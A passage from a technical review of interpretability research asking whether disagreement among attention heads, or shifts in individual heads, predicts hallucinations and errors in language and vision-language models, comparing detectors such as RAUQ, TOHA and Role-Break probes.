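Opposition between components also helps explain why removing a head can change the output less than expected. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* illustrates this with a head that adds 0.5 to the score of the correct word. If removing the head lowers the score by only 0.2, changes elsewhere in the model have made up the other 0.3. The compensation varies widely between prompts and sometimes exceeds the head's original contribution.

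McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, removed whole attention layers from a 7-billion-parameter model. A later attention layer often then increased its support for the model's original answer. Late MLPs, which normally lowered that answer's score, lowered it less. When the removed layer was in the middle of the network, these changes together restored about 70 percent of the lost score.

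Some heads contribute little unless others are missing. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) looks at eight known backup heads for the name test in GPT-2 small. Ranking heads by the effect of removing each one separately barely distinguished the backups from other heads (AUROC 0.60). Ranking them by how much their importance grew after the main heads were removed distinguished them much better (AUROC 0.94). A disagreement score from a normal run may therefore miss backup heads that are available but inactive.

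Other components compensate without changing how they work. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, tested four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on pairs of true and false statements that the models judged correctly. In each model, one or two neurons carried just over half of the effect on the verdict. Ahmad and colleagues varied the signal from these neurons and measured how much later components supported the verdict. The relationship was close to a straight line:

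E = c + γλ

E is a component's support for the verdict, c is a constant and γ is the slope. The signal λ is 1 in a normal run, 0 when the difference between true and false is removed, and −1 when it is reversed. Suppose c is 0.5 and γ is −2. The component opposes the verdict by 1.5 in a normal run, but supports it by 0.5 when the signal is removed and by 2.5 when it is reversed. The component follows the same rule, E = c + γλ, in all three cases, even though it seems to compensate when the main signal fails.

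Ahmad and colleagues call components with a negative slope counterweights. They tested 81 components, which were neurons and other small parts of the network rather than whole heads, and found that 52 were counterweights. They chose components connected to words for true and false, so the proportion may differ elsewhere. In the name test on GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could affect followed the same rule, and all seven were counterweights.

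### Disagreement on a right answer, agreement on a wrong one

Suppose three heads contribute +3, +1 and −1.5 to the right answer's score minus the wrong answer's score, for a total of +2.5. The third head lowers the right answer's lead, perhaps because it suppresses copied words. If these are the only two possible answers and nothing else affects their scores, the model still gives the right answer a probability of about 92 percent.

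On another question, the contributions are −1, −0.5 and −1, so every head raises the probability of the wrong answer. They total −2.5, which gives that answer a probability of about 92 percent. The standard deviation of the contributions is 1.84 for the right answer and 0.24 for the wrong one. A monitor that treated disagreement as a warning would flag the right answer and miss the error. Output probability would not distinguish the two cases either.

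An error may also come from outside the heads. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026) traces sign errors in mathematics and finds no single head that carries the wrong sign. The strongest head had less than 7 percent of the combined effect of the MLPs, and removing it changed none of the answers. Disagreement between heads could stay at its usual level while the MLPs produce such an error.

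A monitor that compares the chosen answer with the runner-up can calculate the share of the heads' total absolute contribution that opposes the choice. In the example, this share is 27 percent (1.5 out of 5.5) for the right answer and zero for the wrong one.

The meaning of these values depends on the model's normal level of conflict. Suppose the opposing share on ordinary correct answers averages 25 percent in one model and 5 percent in another, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points in both. A value of 27 percent is unremarkable in the first model but more than four standard deviations above average in the second. A value of zero is five standard deviations below average in the first model and only one below in the second.

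The same applies to individual heads. A contribution of −1.5 may be normal for a head that usually suppresses the leading answer, while a positive contribution from it would be unusual. The baseline also has to come from similar prompts, because contradictory information in a prompt can increase conflict among heads even when the model answers correctly.

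## Do heads disagree more when the model is wrong?

Few studies have compared disagreement between attention heads with labelled errors, and the two main ones have opposite results. Heads seem to disagree more when a model describing an image mentions objects that aren't there, but when a model works from a text passage, they mostly disagree more on text that is faithful to the passage. Much of this conflict may come from how the studies treat attention that falls outside the image or passage.

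### Divergence on objects that are not in the image

*Devils in Middle Layers of Large Vision-Language Models* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) studies captions that LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open model that can describe images, wrote for 2,000 photographs from the COCO collection. COCO's annotations list the objects in each photograph, so the researchers could sort the objects the model named into 4,397 real and 1,842 hallucinated ones. They then looked at heat maps of individual heads in layers 5 to 18. When the model correctly wrote "bus", the heads attended to different details of the bus, but when it wrongly wrote "people", they attended to several unrelated objects.

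These heat maps are selected examples, and Jiang and colleagues did not compute a disagreement score from them. They measured the total attention to the image, which was lower for hallucinated objects and detected them with an AUROC of about 0.74.

Li and colleagues, whose study shares an author with that paper, measured the scattered attention in image descriptions, also working mainly with LLaVA-1.5-7B and COCO. The entropy of the heads' averaged attention was higher on hallucinated tokens than on real ones (p < 0.01). Real tokens clustered around a low entropy, while hallucinated tokens formed two clusters with a long tail of high values.

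Weaker attention to the image does not explain the higher entropy of hallucinated tokens. Li and colleagues calculated the entropy from the raw weights on image tokens, without rescaling them to add up to 1. If attention is spread evenly over 100 image tokens and their total share falls from 40 to 20 percent, this entropy falls from 2.21 to 1.24. Hallucinated tokens had higher entropy even though models tend to attend less to the image when they produce them. But averaged attention can also have high entropy because each head is unfocused, even if the heads agree.

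Li and colleagues' other measure, D, does isolate disagreement. It is the divergence of individual heads from their average. They grouped tokens by D and calculated the entropy of the model's output probabilities in each group. Output entropy rose with D for both real and hallucinated tokens.

The statistical tests for D therefore measure its link with the model's uncertainty, not with hallucination. The same chart also shows the hallucination rate rising with D, which is the most direct evidence that heads disagree more on errors. But Li and colleagues give no AUROC for D, and the detection curves in their paper evaluate a different quantity, the gap between the strongest attention to text and to the image. Since D rises with output entropy, and hallucinated tokens have higher output entropy than real ones, D may add no information about errors beyond what the output probabilities already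 provide. Comparing real and hallucinated tokens with the same output entropy would show whether it does.

Li and colleagues also offer a theoretical argument that heads should be alike. They derive an upper bound on the complexity of a one-layer transformer, where a lower bound gives a better guarantee that the model will work on new data. The bound is proportional to

√(Hā² + Σ_h (a_h − ā)²)

Here a_h is the product of limits on the sizes of head h's weight matrices, and ā is the average of a_h over the H heads. For a given average, the bound is lowest when all the a_h are equal. The expression under the root equals Σ_h a_h², so it depends on how large the heads' weights can be, not on where the heads attend. Two heads with equal a_h give the lowest bound for their average even if they attend to opposite corners of every image.

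*Multi-Head Attention as Ensemble Nadaraya-Watson Estimation* (2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. It treats each head as a separate statistical estimator and finds that the average error falls as the heads become less correlated. The result covers a single attention layer and assumes that tokens are independent. Both theories compare one model design with another, so they do not predict whether a given model's heads will disagree when it makes an error.

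### Convergence on unfaithful text

Matys and colleagues expected heads to become alike when a model produces unreliable text, because the model would have no clear point of focus. They tested chat versions of Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Phi-3.5-mini and Gemma-2-9B on prompts that included a source text. The models answered 1,535 questions from Natural Questions and 896 from HotPotQA, and summarised 1,000 news articles from each of CNN/Daily Mail and XSum.

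OpenAI's GPT-4o marked which tokens in the responses were hallucinated. A human expert also labelled 75 samples, and Cohen's kappa between the expert and GPT-4o was 0.7, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Matys and colleagues divided the responses into overlapping windows of eight tokens and counted a window as hallucinated if it contained any hallucinated token.

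Matys and colleagues compared the average Jensen–Shannon distance for each head on faithful and hallucinated text. For most models and datasets, the distance was higher on faithful text, and for some datasets this was true of almost every head. So heads mostly became more alike on hallucinations, as the researchers had expected. Neighbouring windows share seven of their eight tokens, so significance tests that treat windows as independent make these differences look more certain than they are. Total attention to the passage was also mostly higher on faithful text.

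They then trained a logistic regression, a simple type of probe, to detect hallucinated windows from one value per head. They trained separate versions on each head's average cosine similarity to the other heads, its Jensen–Shannon distance, and the plain sum of its attention to the passage. The table shows two AUROCs for each version. The first is from cross-validation, which tests the probe on held-out parts of the training dataset. The second is from the other task, so a probe trained on Natural Questions is tested on CNN/Daily Mail summaries, and vice versa.

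| Model | Training data | Cosine similarity | Jensen–Shannon distance | Plain sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Questions | 0.853 / 0.713 | 0.765 / 0.721 | 0.799 / 0.710 |
| Llama-2-7B | Summaries | 0.875 / 0.684 | 0.833 / 0.609 | 0.885 / 0.660 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Questions | 0.797 / 0.687 | 0.851 / 0.722 | 0.866 / 0.700 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Summaries | 0.930 / 0.846 | 0.875 / 0.853 | 0.910 / 0.850 |
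| Phi-3.5-mini | Questions | 0.663 / 0.578 | 0.790 / 0.647 | 0.750 / 0.619 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | Summaries | 0.799 / 0.623 | 0.835 / 0.636 | 0.790 / 0.632 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Questions | 0.830 / 0.591 | 0.764 / 0.593 | 0.725 / 0.606 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Summaries | 0.778 / 0.637 | 0.732 / 0.625 | 0.736 / 0.625 |

Averaged over the eight rows, all three versions score between 0.81 and 0.82 on the training dataset and between 0.67 and 0.68 on the other task. Comparing heads with one another was not consistently better than adding up how much attention each head gave the passage, and Matys and colleagues recommend the plain sum as the default. All the scores are somewhat optimistic, because the researchers tried several ways of selecting heads and these are the results for the method that did best on the test sets.

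Changing the dataset can affect a probe's score even when the task stays the same. For Llama-3.1, the Jensen–Shannon probe trained on Natural Questions scored 0.845 on HotPotQA, but the one trained on CNN/Daily Mail scored only 0.715 on XSum.

In *SYMLoc*, Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur (2025) link hallucination to high "attention variance" in layers 2 to 4 for words such as negations and names. But they average attention over the heads before measuring how it varies between prompts and repeated runs, so their results don't show whether the heads agreed.

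### Why the results might conflict

The treatment of leftover attention is the most promising explanation. Matys and colleagues keep it as an extra entry, while Li and colleagues remove it by rescaling. If every head gives the passage the same share s of its attention, the two treatments are related as follows:

D with the extra entry = s × D after rescaling

d_h with the extra entry = √s × d_h after rescaling

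Suppose s falls from 40 percent on faithful text to 20 percent on hallucinated text. The distance d_h with the extra entry then falls by 29 percent, even if the heads distribute their attention within the passage as before. The heads would seem to agree more, although the model was only attending less to the passage.

Attention to the first token could cause such a fall in disagreement. *Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Topological Divergence on Attention Graphs* (2025) identifies heads that often attend strongly to the first token on hallucinated text and less on faithful text. In Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, many of these heads are among the model's strongest copying heads, which are known to attend to the first token when there is nothing to copy. If several heads do this at once, they become more alike by any measure that includes attention to the first token.

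Rescaling may have the opposite effect on the image results. It gives every head equal influence on D, so if weak attention tends to be scattered, D will rise when heads attend less to the image. The two studies may therefore be measuring the same change, a drop in attention to the source, even though one score falls and the other rises.

Cosine similarity could test this. It stays the same if a head gives every passage token half as much attention, so a higher cosine similarity on hallucinated text would show that heads really do converge within the passage. Matys and colleagues used cosine similarity in a probe, but they compared faithful and hallucinated text using only the plain sum and the Jensen–Shannon distance. Computing D with and without rescaling on the same tokens would also test this directly.

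A token's position in the answer also complicates the comparison. Li and colleagues found that attention to the image declines as a description gets longer, and that hallucinated objects mostly appear late. Attention to a text passage tends to decline in the same way. A comparison that ignores position therefore partly compares early tokens with late ones. Matys and colleagues tried to correct for this in their probe, but not in their comparison of average distances.

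A token's position does not explain every change in attention when the model makes an error. In *Role-Break in Attention Heads*, Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026) matched hallucinated tokens in image descriptions with faithful tokens at similar positions. They still found consistent differences in how individual heads divided their attention among the image and parts of the text. They did not measure disagreement between heads, so position could still explain some of the conflicting findings on whether heads disagree more or less when the model is wrong.

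Layer choice is a weaker explanation. Li and colleagues averaged D over all layers, while Matys and colleagues examined each head separately. Choosing different layers could have reversed the result in datasets where the heads were more mixed, but not in those where almost every head had a higher distance on faithful text.

Heads may also need to behave differently on images and text. A word such as "bus" usually refers to one region of a picture, so the heads can all attend to that region when the word is right. A faithful sentence about a passage may combine a name from one part with a date from another, so heads could disagree because they are collecting different information. The studies also cover different words, since the image labels apply to objects while GPT-4o could mark any token in a response.

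But the difference between images and text can't fully explain why heads disagree more on errors in some cases and less in others. Wang and colleagues found that the link between attention to the image and hallucination reversed between yes/no questions and free descriptions, even when the images were the same. If the direction of disagreement also depends on the task, a monitor would need a separate rule for each task, even within one kind of input.

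### How a trained probe hides the direction

A probe that detects errors well does not necessarily show whether heads diverge or converge on them, because it learns a separate positive or negative weight for each head. Suppose that on errors head A moves away from the other heads by one standard deviation and head B moves towards them by the same amount. If the two distances are independent and normally distributed, their average gives an AUROC of 0.5, while a probe that subtracts B's distance from A's reaches 0.84.

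If the directions reverse on another dataset, the same probe scores 0.16 there. A new probe trained on that dataset would learn the opposite weights and score 0.84 again. Someone who saw only the two scores of 0.84 could conclude that the signal was stable, although no fixed rule about disagreement works on both datasets.

Something similar happens with real attention data. Wang and colleagues found that hallucination is linked to high values of an attention feature in some heads and low values of the same feature in others, and that averaging over the heads in a layer loses information. Van Dijk warns that the signal in a probe of head focus cannot be reduced to a simple rule about one head. The probe also selected different combinations of heads for different datasets and model families.

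Jiang and colleagues' results suggest that a learned combination of heads can improve on a simple total. Total attention to the image in layers 5 to 18 gave an AUROC of 0.74, while a small neural network given each head's attention to the image in those layers reached 0.90 on test data. Some of this gain may come from giving useful heads more weight, rather than from giving heads opposite signs.

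Even the sign of a head's probe weight does not show whether that head's distance rises or falls on errors. Matys and colleagues kept only heads with positive weights, for which a greater distance raises the predicted risk of hallucination. For Llama-3.1 trained on summaries, this kept 43 percent of the heads, and the resulting probe scored 0.847 on Natural Questions, compared with 0.854 for all heads. Yet across most of the models and datasets, distances were higher on faithful text.

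These results are compatible because the heads' distances are strongly correlated. Suppose head A's distance falls by 1 standard deviation on errors and head B's falls by 0.2, with a correlation of 0.9 between them. The best weights are then proportional to −0.82 for A and +0.70 for B. B gets a positive weight even though its distance falls on errors, because adding it cancels much of the random variation it shares with A.

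To find out whether disagreement itself predicts error, researchers would have to choose one disagreement score, and decide whether high or low values predict error, before seeing the test data. They could then report the score's AUROC without training separate weights for the heads. Li and colleagues' D and Matys and colleagues' average distance are both suitable scores, but neither study reports such a test.

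### Comparing answers instead of attention

Kim, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Attention-Path Fragility as an Uncertainty Signal in Large Language Models*, measured how much a model's predictions disagree when different heads are switched off. After the model had written an answer, they repeated part of the calculation 40 times, each time randomly switching off about 15 percent of the heads in one layer. For every token in the answer, they recorded the probabilities that each run gave to possible next tokens. Their score applies the formula for D to these probabilities instead of to attention weights. The main version gives less weight to disagreement between words with similar meanings.

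This method measures how much the answer depends on which heads take part, rather than comparing what each head favours on its own. It includes the heads' effects on later layers, which direct logit attribution leaves out.

Kim and colleagues looked at answers the model gave a relatively high probability on BabiQA, a set of simple questions about short stories. When switching off heads changed the predictions more than usual, 31 percent of these answers were wrong, compared with 10 percent when the predictions stayed stable. In some errors, most versions of the model with heads switched off repeated the wrong answer, "bedroom", while a minority gave the right one, "garden".

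Much of this signal overlaps with output probability. Kim and colleagues removed the part of the score they could predict from the model's output probabilities and tested what remained. For questions with a source passage, the remainder had an AUROC of 0.54 to 0.60 in five of six combinations of model and dataset. On TriviaQA, where the models had to answer from memory, its AUROC was 0.49 and 0.51, no better than guessing.

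Head disagreement can still help catch confident errors even when its AUROC is modest. Kim and colleagues took the more confident half of Qwen3-4B's answers, then discarded the half of these on which the heads disagreed most. On BabiQA, this cut the error rate from 16 percent to 5.6 percent, while discarding the same number of answers by output entropy left it at 9.2 percent. On TriviaQA, output entropy worked slightly better, leaving 13.3 percent of answers wrong compared with 14.7 percent for disagreement.

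These results support using disagreement among heads as a warning of error when the model has to find the answer in its prompt. One exception was Llama-2-7B on BabiQA, where switching off heads barely changed the model's predictions, whether they were right or wrong. Kim and colleagues also tested only base models, which have not gone through the post-training that makes confident errors more common.

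Conflict between answers can also occur inside a single head. In *Scaling Reasoning Hop Exposes Weaknesses*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) studied tasks that require long chains of simple steps. Where Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct got a token wrong, they applied the model's scoring step to two of the heads that contributed most to the answer. Among the words these heads promoted, the wrong token ranked 2.47 on average and the right token 4.33, so both were near the top within the same heads.

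Six of the ten heads that contributed most to wrong answers were also among the top ten for right answers. A score that compares only each head's top-ranked word could show agreement on the wrong answer and miss the strong support for the right one. The researchers did not test whether a disagreement score detects errors, but they found that the model's output entropy was higher on these errors, so part of the conflict was already visible in the output.

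In other errors, the heads' direct contributions are too small to reveal much. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* measured how strongly each head in Qwen-2.5-72B pushed towards the wrong sign in mathematical answers. The strongest head added 0.36 to the wrong sign's score lead, which averaged 5.19 on a separate set of errors. In a Gemma model, late heads made no direct contribution, but removing them still changed the lead because they acted through later MLPs.

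## Do a few particular heads carry the signal?

An attention head can reveal an error through its own behaviour, whether or not it disagrees with other heads. For example, a head might nearly always attend to the previous word but stop doing so when the model invents something. A monitor could then track that head alone. Several successful detectors use heads individually, without measuring how much they differ from one another. If only a few heads carry the signal, a score that compares all heads may mostly measure differences unrelated to errors.

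### Attention to the previous token

In *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads*, Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B what King Henry is holding in a portrait of Henry VIII. The right answer was gloves and a dagger, but the model's answer included a falcon. One head in layer 29 attended fairly strongly to the previous token throughout the answer, except at "falcon", where its attention fell sharply. Most other heads in the layer gave the previous token little attention at any point.

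This is a selected example, but the researchers also compared clearly right and clearly wrong answers to questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. The head that attended most to the previous token attended to it more for right answers than for wrong ones. Averaging over all the heads in the layer largely hid this difference. If one head out of 32 lowers its attention from 0.6 to 0.2 and the others stay the same, the average falls by only 0.0125.

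Their detector, RAUQ, therefore uses one head per layer. For each answer, it picks the head with the highest average attention to the previous token, which requires no labelled errors. It then calculates a confidence for each token:

c_i = αP_i + (1 − α) a_i c_{i−1}

P_i is the probability the model gave token i, a_i is the selected head's attention from that token to the previous one, and c_{i−1} is the previous token's confidence. The first token's confidence is its probability. For example, if α is 0.2, the token's probability is 0.7 and the previous token's confidence is 0.9, the token's confidence is 0.57 when the head's attention is 0.6 and 0.21 when it is 0.1. A layer's uncertainty is the average of −ln c_i over the answer, and RAUQ takes the highest value among the middle layers.

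Most of RAUQ's performance comes from the output probabilities. Over four base models and three kinds of task (question answering, summarisation and translation), its average AUROC was 0.716, compared with 0.710 for perplexity, which uses only those probabilities. Vazhentsev and colleagues mainly report the prediction rejection ratio, which measures how much the remaining answers improve as a detector discards the most suspect ones (0 is no better than discarding at random, and 1 is ideal). On this measure, with Llama-3.1-8B, a score based only on attention within the answer reached 0.101 with all heads and 0.144 with the selected heads, while perplexity reached 0.370 and RAUQ 0.413. For instruction-tuned models the researchers set α to 0.9, so the attention term had a weight of only 0.1.

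Two further tests cast doubt on the idea that the signal depends on a sudden drop in one head's attention. Comparing the head's attention with its average earlier in the answer should make such a drop stand out, but it lowered the rejection ratio to 0.37 or less. When the researchers replaced the attention weights with importance scores calculated from gradients, the average over seven datasets fell only from 0.444 to 0.440. The selected heads may be a convenient place to read a signal that is also available elsewhere in the network.

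Vazhentsev and colleagues also looked at the wrong answers that RAUQ scored as least uncertain. Most were common misbeliefs, which are stable errors that a model may produce without any internal sign of uncertainty.

### Links between an answer and its source

*Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Topological Divergence on Attention Graphs* presents TOHA, a method that measures how strongly individual heads connect an answer to the prompt. It is meant for models that answer from a supplied text. For each head, TOHA sets the distance between two tokens to 1 minus the attention weight. It finds the set of links with the smallest total length that connects every answer token to the prompt, directly or through other answer tokens, and divides that length by the number of answer tokens.

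Suppose an answer has two tokens. The first gives a prompt token a weight of 0.8. The second gives a prompt token 0.3 and the first answer token 0.6. The shortest links have lengths of 0.2 and 0.4, so the score is 0.3. If the first token's strongest weight on the prompt were 0.2, the shortest links would be 0.7 and 0.4, and the score would rise to 0.55.

TOHA uses a small set of labelled answers to rank heads by how much higher their average score is for hallucinated answers than for faithful ones. It keeps between one and ten heads and averages their scores, though even a single head worked well. The same four heads in Mistral-7B, and the same three in Llama-2-7B, best separated hallucinated answers from faithful ones across three datasets.

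The results depended heavily on the task. With Mistral-7B, the AUROC was 0.96 on SQuAD, a reading comprehension test, and 0.89 on CoQA, a set of conversational questions about passages, but only 0.60 on news summaries. The AUROC also fell on single-word answers, which leave few links to measure. In long answers, there can be too few false words to change the average much.

TOHA often selects copying heads, which researchers can find without any examples of hallucination. Replacing the selected heads with the four strongest copying heads barely changed the result for Llama-2-7B on CoQA (from 0.90 to 0.89), but lowered it from 0.89 to 0.77 for Mistral-7B. Copying therefore seems to explain much of the signal in Llama-2-7B and less of it in Mistral-7B.

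It is less clear why the score rises on hallucinations, since these heads then often attend strongly to the first token. If that token counts as part of the prompt, a strong link to it shortens the total, and so lowers the score, as much as a strong link to the relevant fact would. The score could then rise only if other links became weaker.

### How widely each head spreads its attention

Other detectors start with every head and let a probe decide which ones matter. Ostmeier and colleagues give their probe the 2-Rényi entropy of each head, averaged over the tokens of the answer:

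R_h = −ln Σ_i p_h(i)²

Like the ordinary attention entropy used earlier, this measure is zero when a head attends to a single token and ln N when it attends equally to N tokens. Large weights influence it more than they influence ordinary entropy. For weights of 0.9 and 0.1, it is 0.20, while ordinary entropy is 0.33.

Ostmeier and colleagues argue that training tends to remove attention patterns that respond strongly to small changes, and that high entropy marks such patterns. If so, high entropy during an answer would suggest that the model has not learned the material well. In the 1-billion-parameter OLMo2 model, the entropy of the heads did fall during training.

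The link between entropy and sensitivity is weaker than the argument requires. The paper measures sensitivity by the Schatten-2 norm of the softmax's derivatives, the square root of the sum of their squares. This norm is zero when a head attends to one token, 0.5 when it attends equally to two, and about 0.1 when it attends equally to 100, so sensitivity rises and then falls as attention spreads. The theory also does not explain why high entropy counts towards a right answer in some heads and towards a wrong one in others in the trained probe.

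The probe's AUROC before the model begins to answer also varied by task. It was 0.79 for both TriviaQA and MedMCQA, a medical multiple-choice test, but 0.60 for HotpotQA, where the prompt includes long passages that contain the answer. The heads' early behaviour may partly reflect whether the model knows the subject, which matters less when the prompt supplies the facts. Averaged over the models and datasets, the head-entropy probe scored 0.74, compared with 0.63 for a probe on the model's final hidden states.

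Van Dijk used a sparse probe on three instruction-tuned models with 3 to 7 billion parameters. The probe combined the heads' KL divergences from uniform attention, the measure of focus described earlier. Its AUROC was about 0.84 on TriviaQA, 0.78 to 0.80 on HotpotQA and 0.77 to 0.95 on GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems.

Van Dijk suggests that a head may spread its attention when the model lacks knowledge, but focus on misleading tokens when the model is confidently wrong. Extremely focused attention was more common in wrong answers to TriviaQA questions. If both kinds of error occur, neither focused nor unfocused attention can serve as a general sign of error.

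### Departures from a head's usual behaviour

Wang and colleagues compare each head with its own past behaviour. They study models that describe images, and measure how much of each head's attention goes to four sources: the system prompt, the image, the user's text and the model's own output so far. A head's usual role is its average split among these sources on faithful words. If a head normally gives the image 60 percent of its attention, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, a share of 45 percent is three standard deviations below normal. They call such departures on hallucinated words Role-Break, and use a linear probe to combine them over all heads. The final version uses ratios between the shares.

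The average AUROC over six models and four benchmarks was 93.23 out of 100, with 97.0 on yes/no questions and 89.5 on descriptions. The yes/no figure needs careful interpretation because many of the errors were ones the model would not have made. Wang and colleagues inserted both "Yes" and "No" after every question and tested whether the probe could identify the false answer.

The probe had an AUROC of 97 on the inserted answers, but its effect on the model's own answers is a better guide. Using the probe to reverse those answers raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy on POPE, which asks whether an object is in a picture, from 86.4 to 89.3 percent, a net reduction of about a fifth in the model's errors.

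Keeping the heads separate improved the predictions, but comparing each head with its usual role added almost nothing. For LLaVA's image descriptions, a probe on attention shares averaged within each layer had an AUROC of 0.827. Using each head's share separately raised it to 0.926. Subtracting each head's usual share and dividing by its standard deviation left the AUROC at 0.926, since a linear probe can make these adjustments itself.

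Keeping heads separate also helped with other measurements. When Wang and colleagues replaced the four attention shares with each head's KL divergence from uniform attention, a measure similar to van Dijk's, the AUROC on LLaVA's descriptions was 0.904, compared with 0.931 for the full method. Their experiments do not show whether these changes in attention cause hallucinations, result from them or reflect an attempt to correct them.

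### A few heads or many?

RAUQ and TOHA seem to show that a few heads carry the signal, but van Dijk's experiments suggest that it is spread more widely. On TriviaQA with Llama-3.2-3B, the probe had an AUROC of 0.858. Removing the 50 heads with the largest weights, out of 672, raised it to 0.872, while removing the middle layers lowered it to 0.844. In these tests, van Dijk removed the heads' values only from the probe's input and did not change the language model.

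These results are compatible if many heads carry much the same information. Suppose ten heads each have an AUROC of 0.75, and their values are normally distributed with equal spread. If the correlation between any two heads is 0.8, averaging all ten raises the AUROC only to 0.77. A detector could then use one head, or discard the best few and use the others, with little loss. If the correlation were 0.2, averaging all ten would raise the AUROC to 0.90, and using only one head would lose much of the signal.

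TOHA's experiments suggest that a few heads do not carry the whole signal. For Mistral-7B on MS MARCO, a set of questions with long answers, a probe given the scores of all heads reached 0.86, compared with 0.76 for TOHA's selected heads. On CoQA, the probe reached 0.98, compared with 0.89 for the selected heads. Some of the gain may come from fitting the probe's weights rather than using more heads.

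In the image models, the changes were somewhat concentrated. Wang and colleagues used half the data to find the tenth of heads that changed most on hallucinated words. In the other half, those heads accounted for 21 to 33 percent of the total squared change, compared with 10 to 12 percent by chance. The remaining heads accounted for at least two thirds of the change.

Van Dijk found no head that the probe selected on all four datasets, although it selected one head in Mistral-7B on three. This is limited evidence against a shared set of heads, because the penalty that makes the probe sparse often keeps one of several similar heads and drops the others, even though the dropped heads can also be informative. Van Dijk also found no head position shared by all three models, but this is not very informative because heads within a layer are numbered arbitrarily.

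RAUQ's choices look much more stable. In 11 of the 13 layers it used in Llama-3.1-8B, RAUQ most often selected the same head for translation as for conversational questions. But it selects heads based on how much they attend to the previous token, not how well they detect errors, so the overlap mainly shows that these heads attend to the previous token on both tasks.

### What a single disagreement score leaves out

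Cosine similarity, the divergence D and the variance of entropy all treat the heads in a layer alike. If two heads exchanged their attention patterns, none of these scores would change, even if the new patterns were abnormal for both heads. A probe with a separate weight for each head could detect the exchange.

Wang and colleagues' shuffling experiment gives an idea of how much it matters which head each departure comes from. They randomly reassigned the departures to different heads without changing their values. On image descriptions, the probe's AUROC fell from 0.913 to 0.796 for LLaVA-1.5-7B and from 0.904 to 0.742 for Qwen3-VL-8B. On yes/no questions it fell less, to 0.882 and 0.905 respectively.

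Reducing all the departures to their total size lost more, with an AUROC on descriptions of only 0.555 for LLaVA and 0.675 for Qwen. Wang and colleagues next compared hallucinated and faithful words with similar totals, so that the total could not help distinguish them, and the full pattern still reached an AUROC of 0.876 to 0.942 over both models and tasks. Total departure differs from disagreement, since all heads can change while remaining equally far apart, but a single disagreement score also discards which heads changed.

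Disagreement can even fall when a useful head signals an error. Suppose one head in a layer gives the previous token 60 percent of its attention and the other 31 heads give it 5 percent. With all other tokens grouped together, D is 0.033. If the one head's share then drops to 20 percent, as in the falcon example, D falls to 0.004. The heads become more alike because that head now attends to the previous token less than it usually does. In practice, differences in how the heads divide the rest of their attention could easily hide a change this small.

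Different errors can also push the same score in different directions. Wang and colleagues grouped LLaVA's hallucinated words by how they departed from normal and found three patterns. Heads gave more attention than usual to the image in the first group, less to the image in the second, and more to the model's own output in the third. A rule that treats low attention to the image as a warning would miss the first group.

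However, the direction of each head's change mattered less than which head changed. When the researchers kept only the size of each change, the AUROC on descriptions fell by 0.02 for LLaVA and 0.05 for Qwen, and it rose slightly on yes/no questions. A disagreement score could therefore compare each head's distance from the other heads with its usual distance, and give more weight to heads whose changes have predicted errors before. The score would then need labelled examples, like any other probe.

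### New tasks and new models

A head that predicts errors on one task may not do so on another. Ostmeier and colleagues trained their probe on one question set and tested it on two others. The AUROC fell from about 0.85 to 0.68 for the Llama models and from about 0.90 to 0.80 for the Qwen3 models. The AUROC of Lookback Lens, an earlier method that compares each head's attention to the prompt with its attention to the answer so far, fell further on average, from 0.86 to 0.70.

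Vazhentsev and colleagues found a much steeper decline when they tested trained detectors on a dataset left out of training. Lookback Lens fell from a rejection ratio of 0.495 to 0.166, and the trained detector that did best on familiar data fell from 0.538 to 0.220. RAUQ, which does not train on labelled answers, scored 0.432 on the same ten datasets. Perplexity, which also needs no training, averaged about 0.39, well above every trained detector on unfamiliar data. Much of RAUQ's advantage over those detectors therefore comes from avoiding a trained probe rather than from its choice of heads.

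The TOHA paper reports that choosing heads on one dataset and testing them on another made no statistically significant difference for two sets of news summaries. But each test compared only five runs per setting, so it could easily have missed a real loss. The usual AUROCs for these summaries were also only 0.60 and 0.66. The measurement used to choose heads matters too. When heads were chosen by attention entropy instead of by links to the prompt, the best heads on MS MARCO did not carry over to CoQA.

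A probe's weights can't move directly to a different model because the heads are different, but the procedure for finding useful heads can carry over. RAUQ's rule works without labels on models from 360 million to 70 billion parameters, although it is not the best method on every task. Wang and colleagues retrained their probe for each model, including Qwen3.5-9B, in which only 8 of the 32 layers use full attention. That probe had just 128 heads to read but still had an AUROC of 0.96 on image descriptions.

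### Small samples and answer length

A probe with a weight for every head can easily fit accidental patterns when labelled answers are scarce. Van Dijk's highest scores for factual questions, 0.89 to 0.91, come from TruthfulQA, with only 272 questions per run. The models have between 672 and 1,152 heads, so the probe had more inputs than examples. Van Dijk used a sparsity penalty and tested on held-out questions, which reduces the risk. But the probe's predicted probabilities on TruthfulQA were off by about 20 percentage points on average, compared with 6 on TriviaQA, which had 2,000 questions.

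Selecting a few heads reduces the need for labelled data. TOHA performed almost as well with 50 labelled answers as with more, while Ostmeier and colleagues needed about 10,000. With 100 labelled answers on Llama-2-13B, TOHA reached an AUROC of 0.92 on CoQA, compared with 0.65 for an ordinary linear probe. A probe on all heads can also learn from few examples when the task is narrow. Wang and colleagues' detector reached 0.936 on POPE when trained on 50 true and 50 false answers, and 0.969 when trained on the full set, though the answers were again inserted.

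Answer length could explain part of the success of some probes. It predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.64 in van Dijk's check on TriviaQA. Length also affects the inputs to van Dijk's probe, because a head's divergence from uniform attention, ln t − E_h, grows with the number of available tokens t. If a head's entropy stays constant after a 30-token prompt, its average divergence is 0.23 nats higher over a 30-token answer than over a 10-token one, although the head is no more focused in absolute terms.

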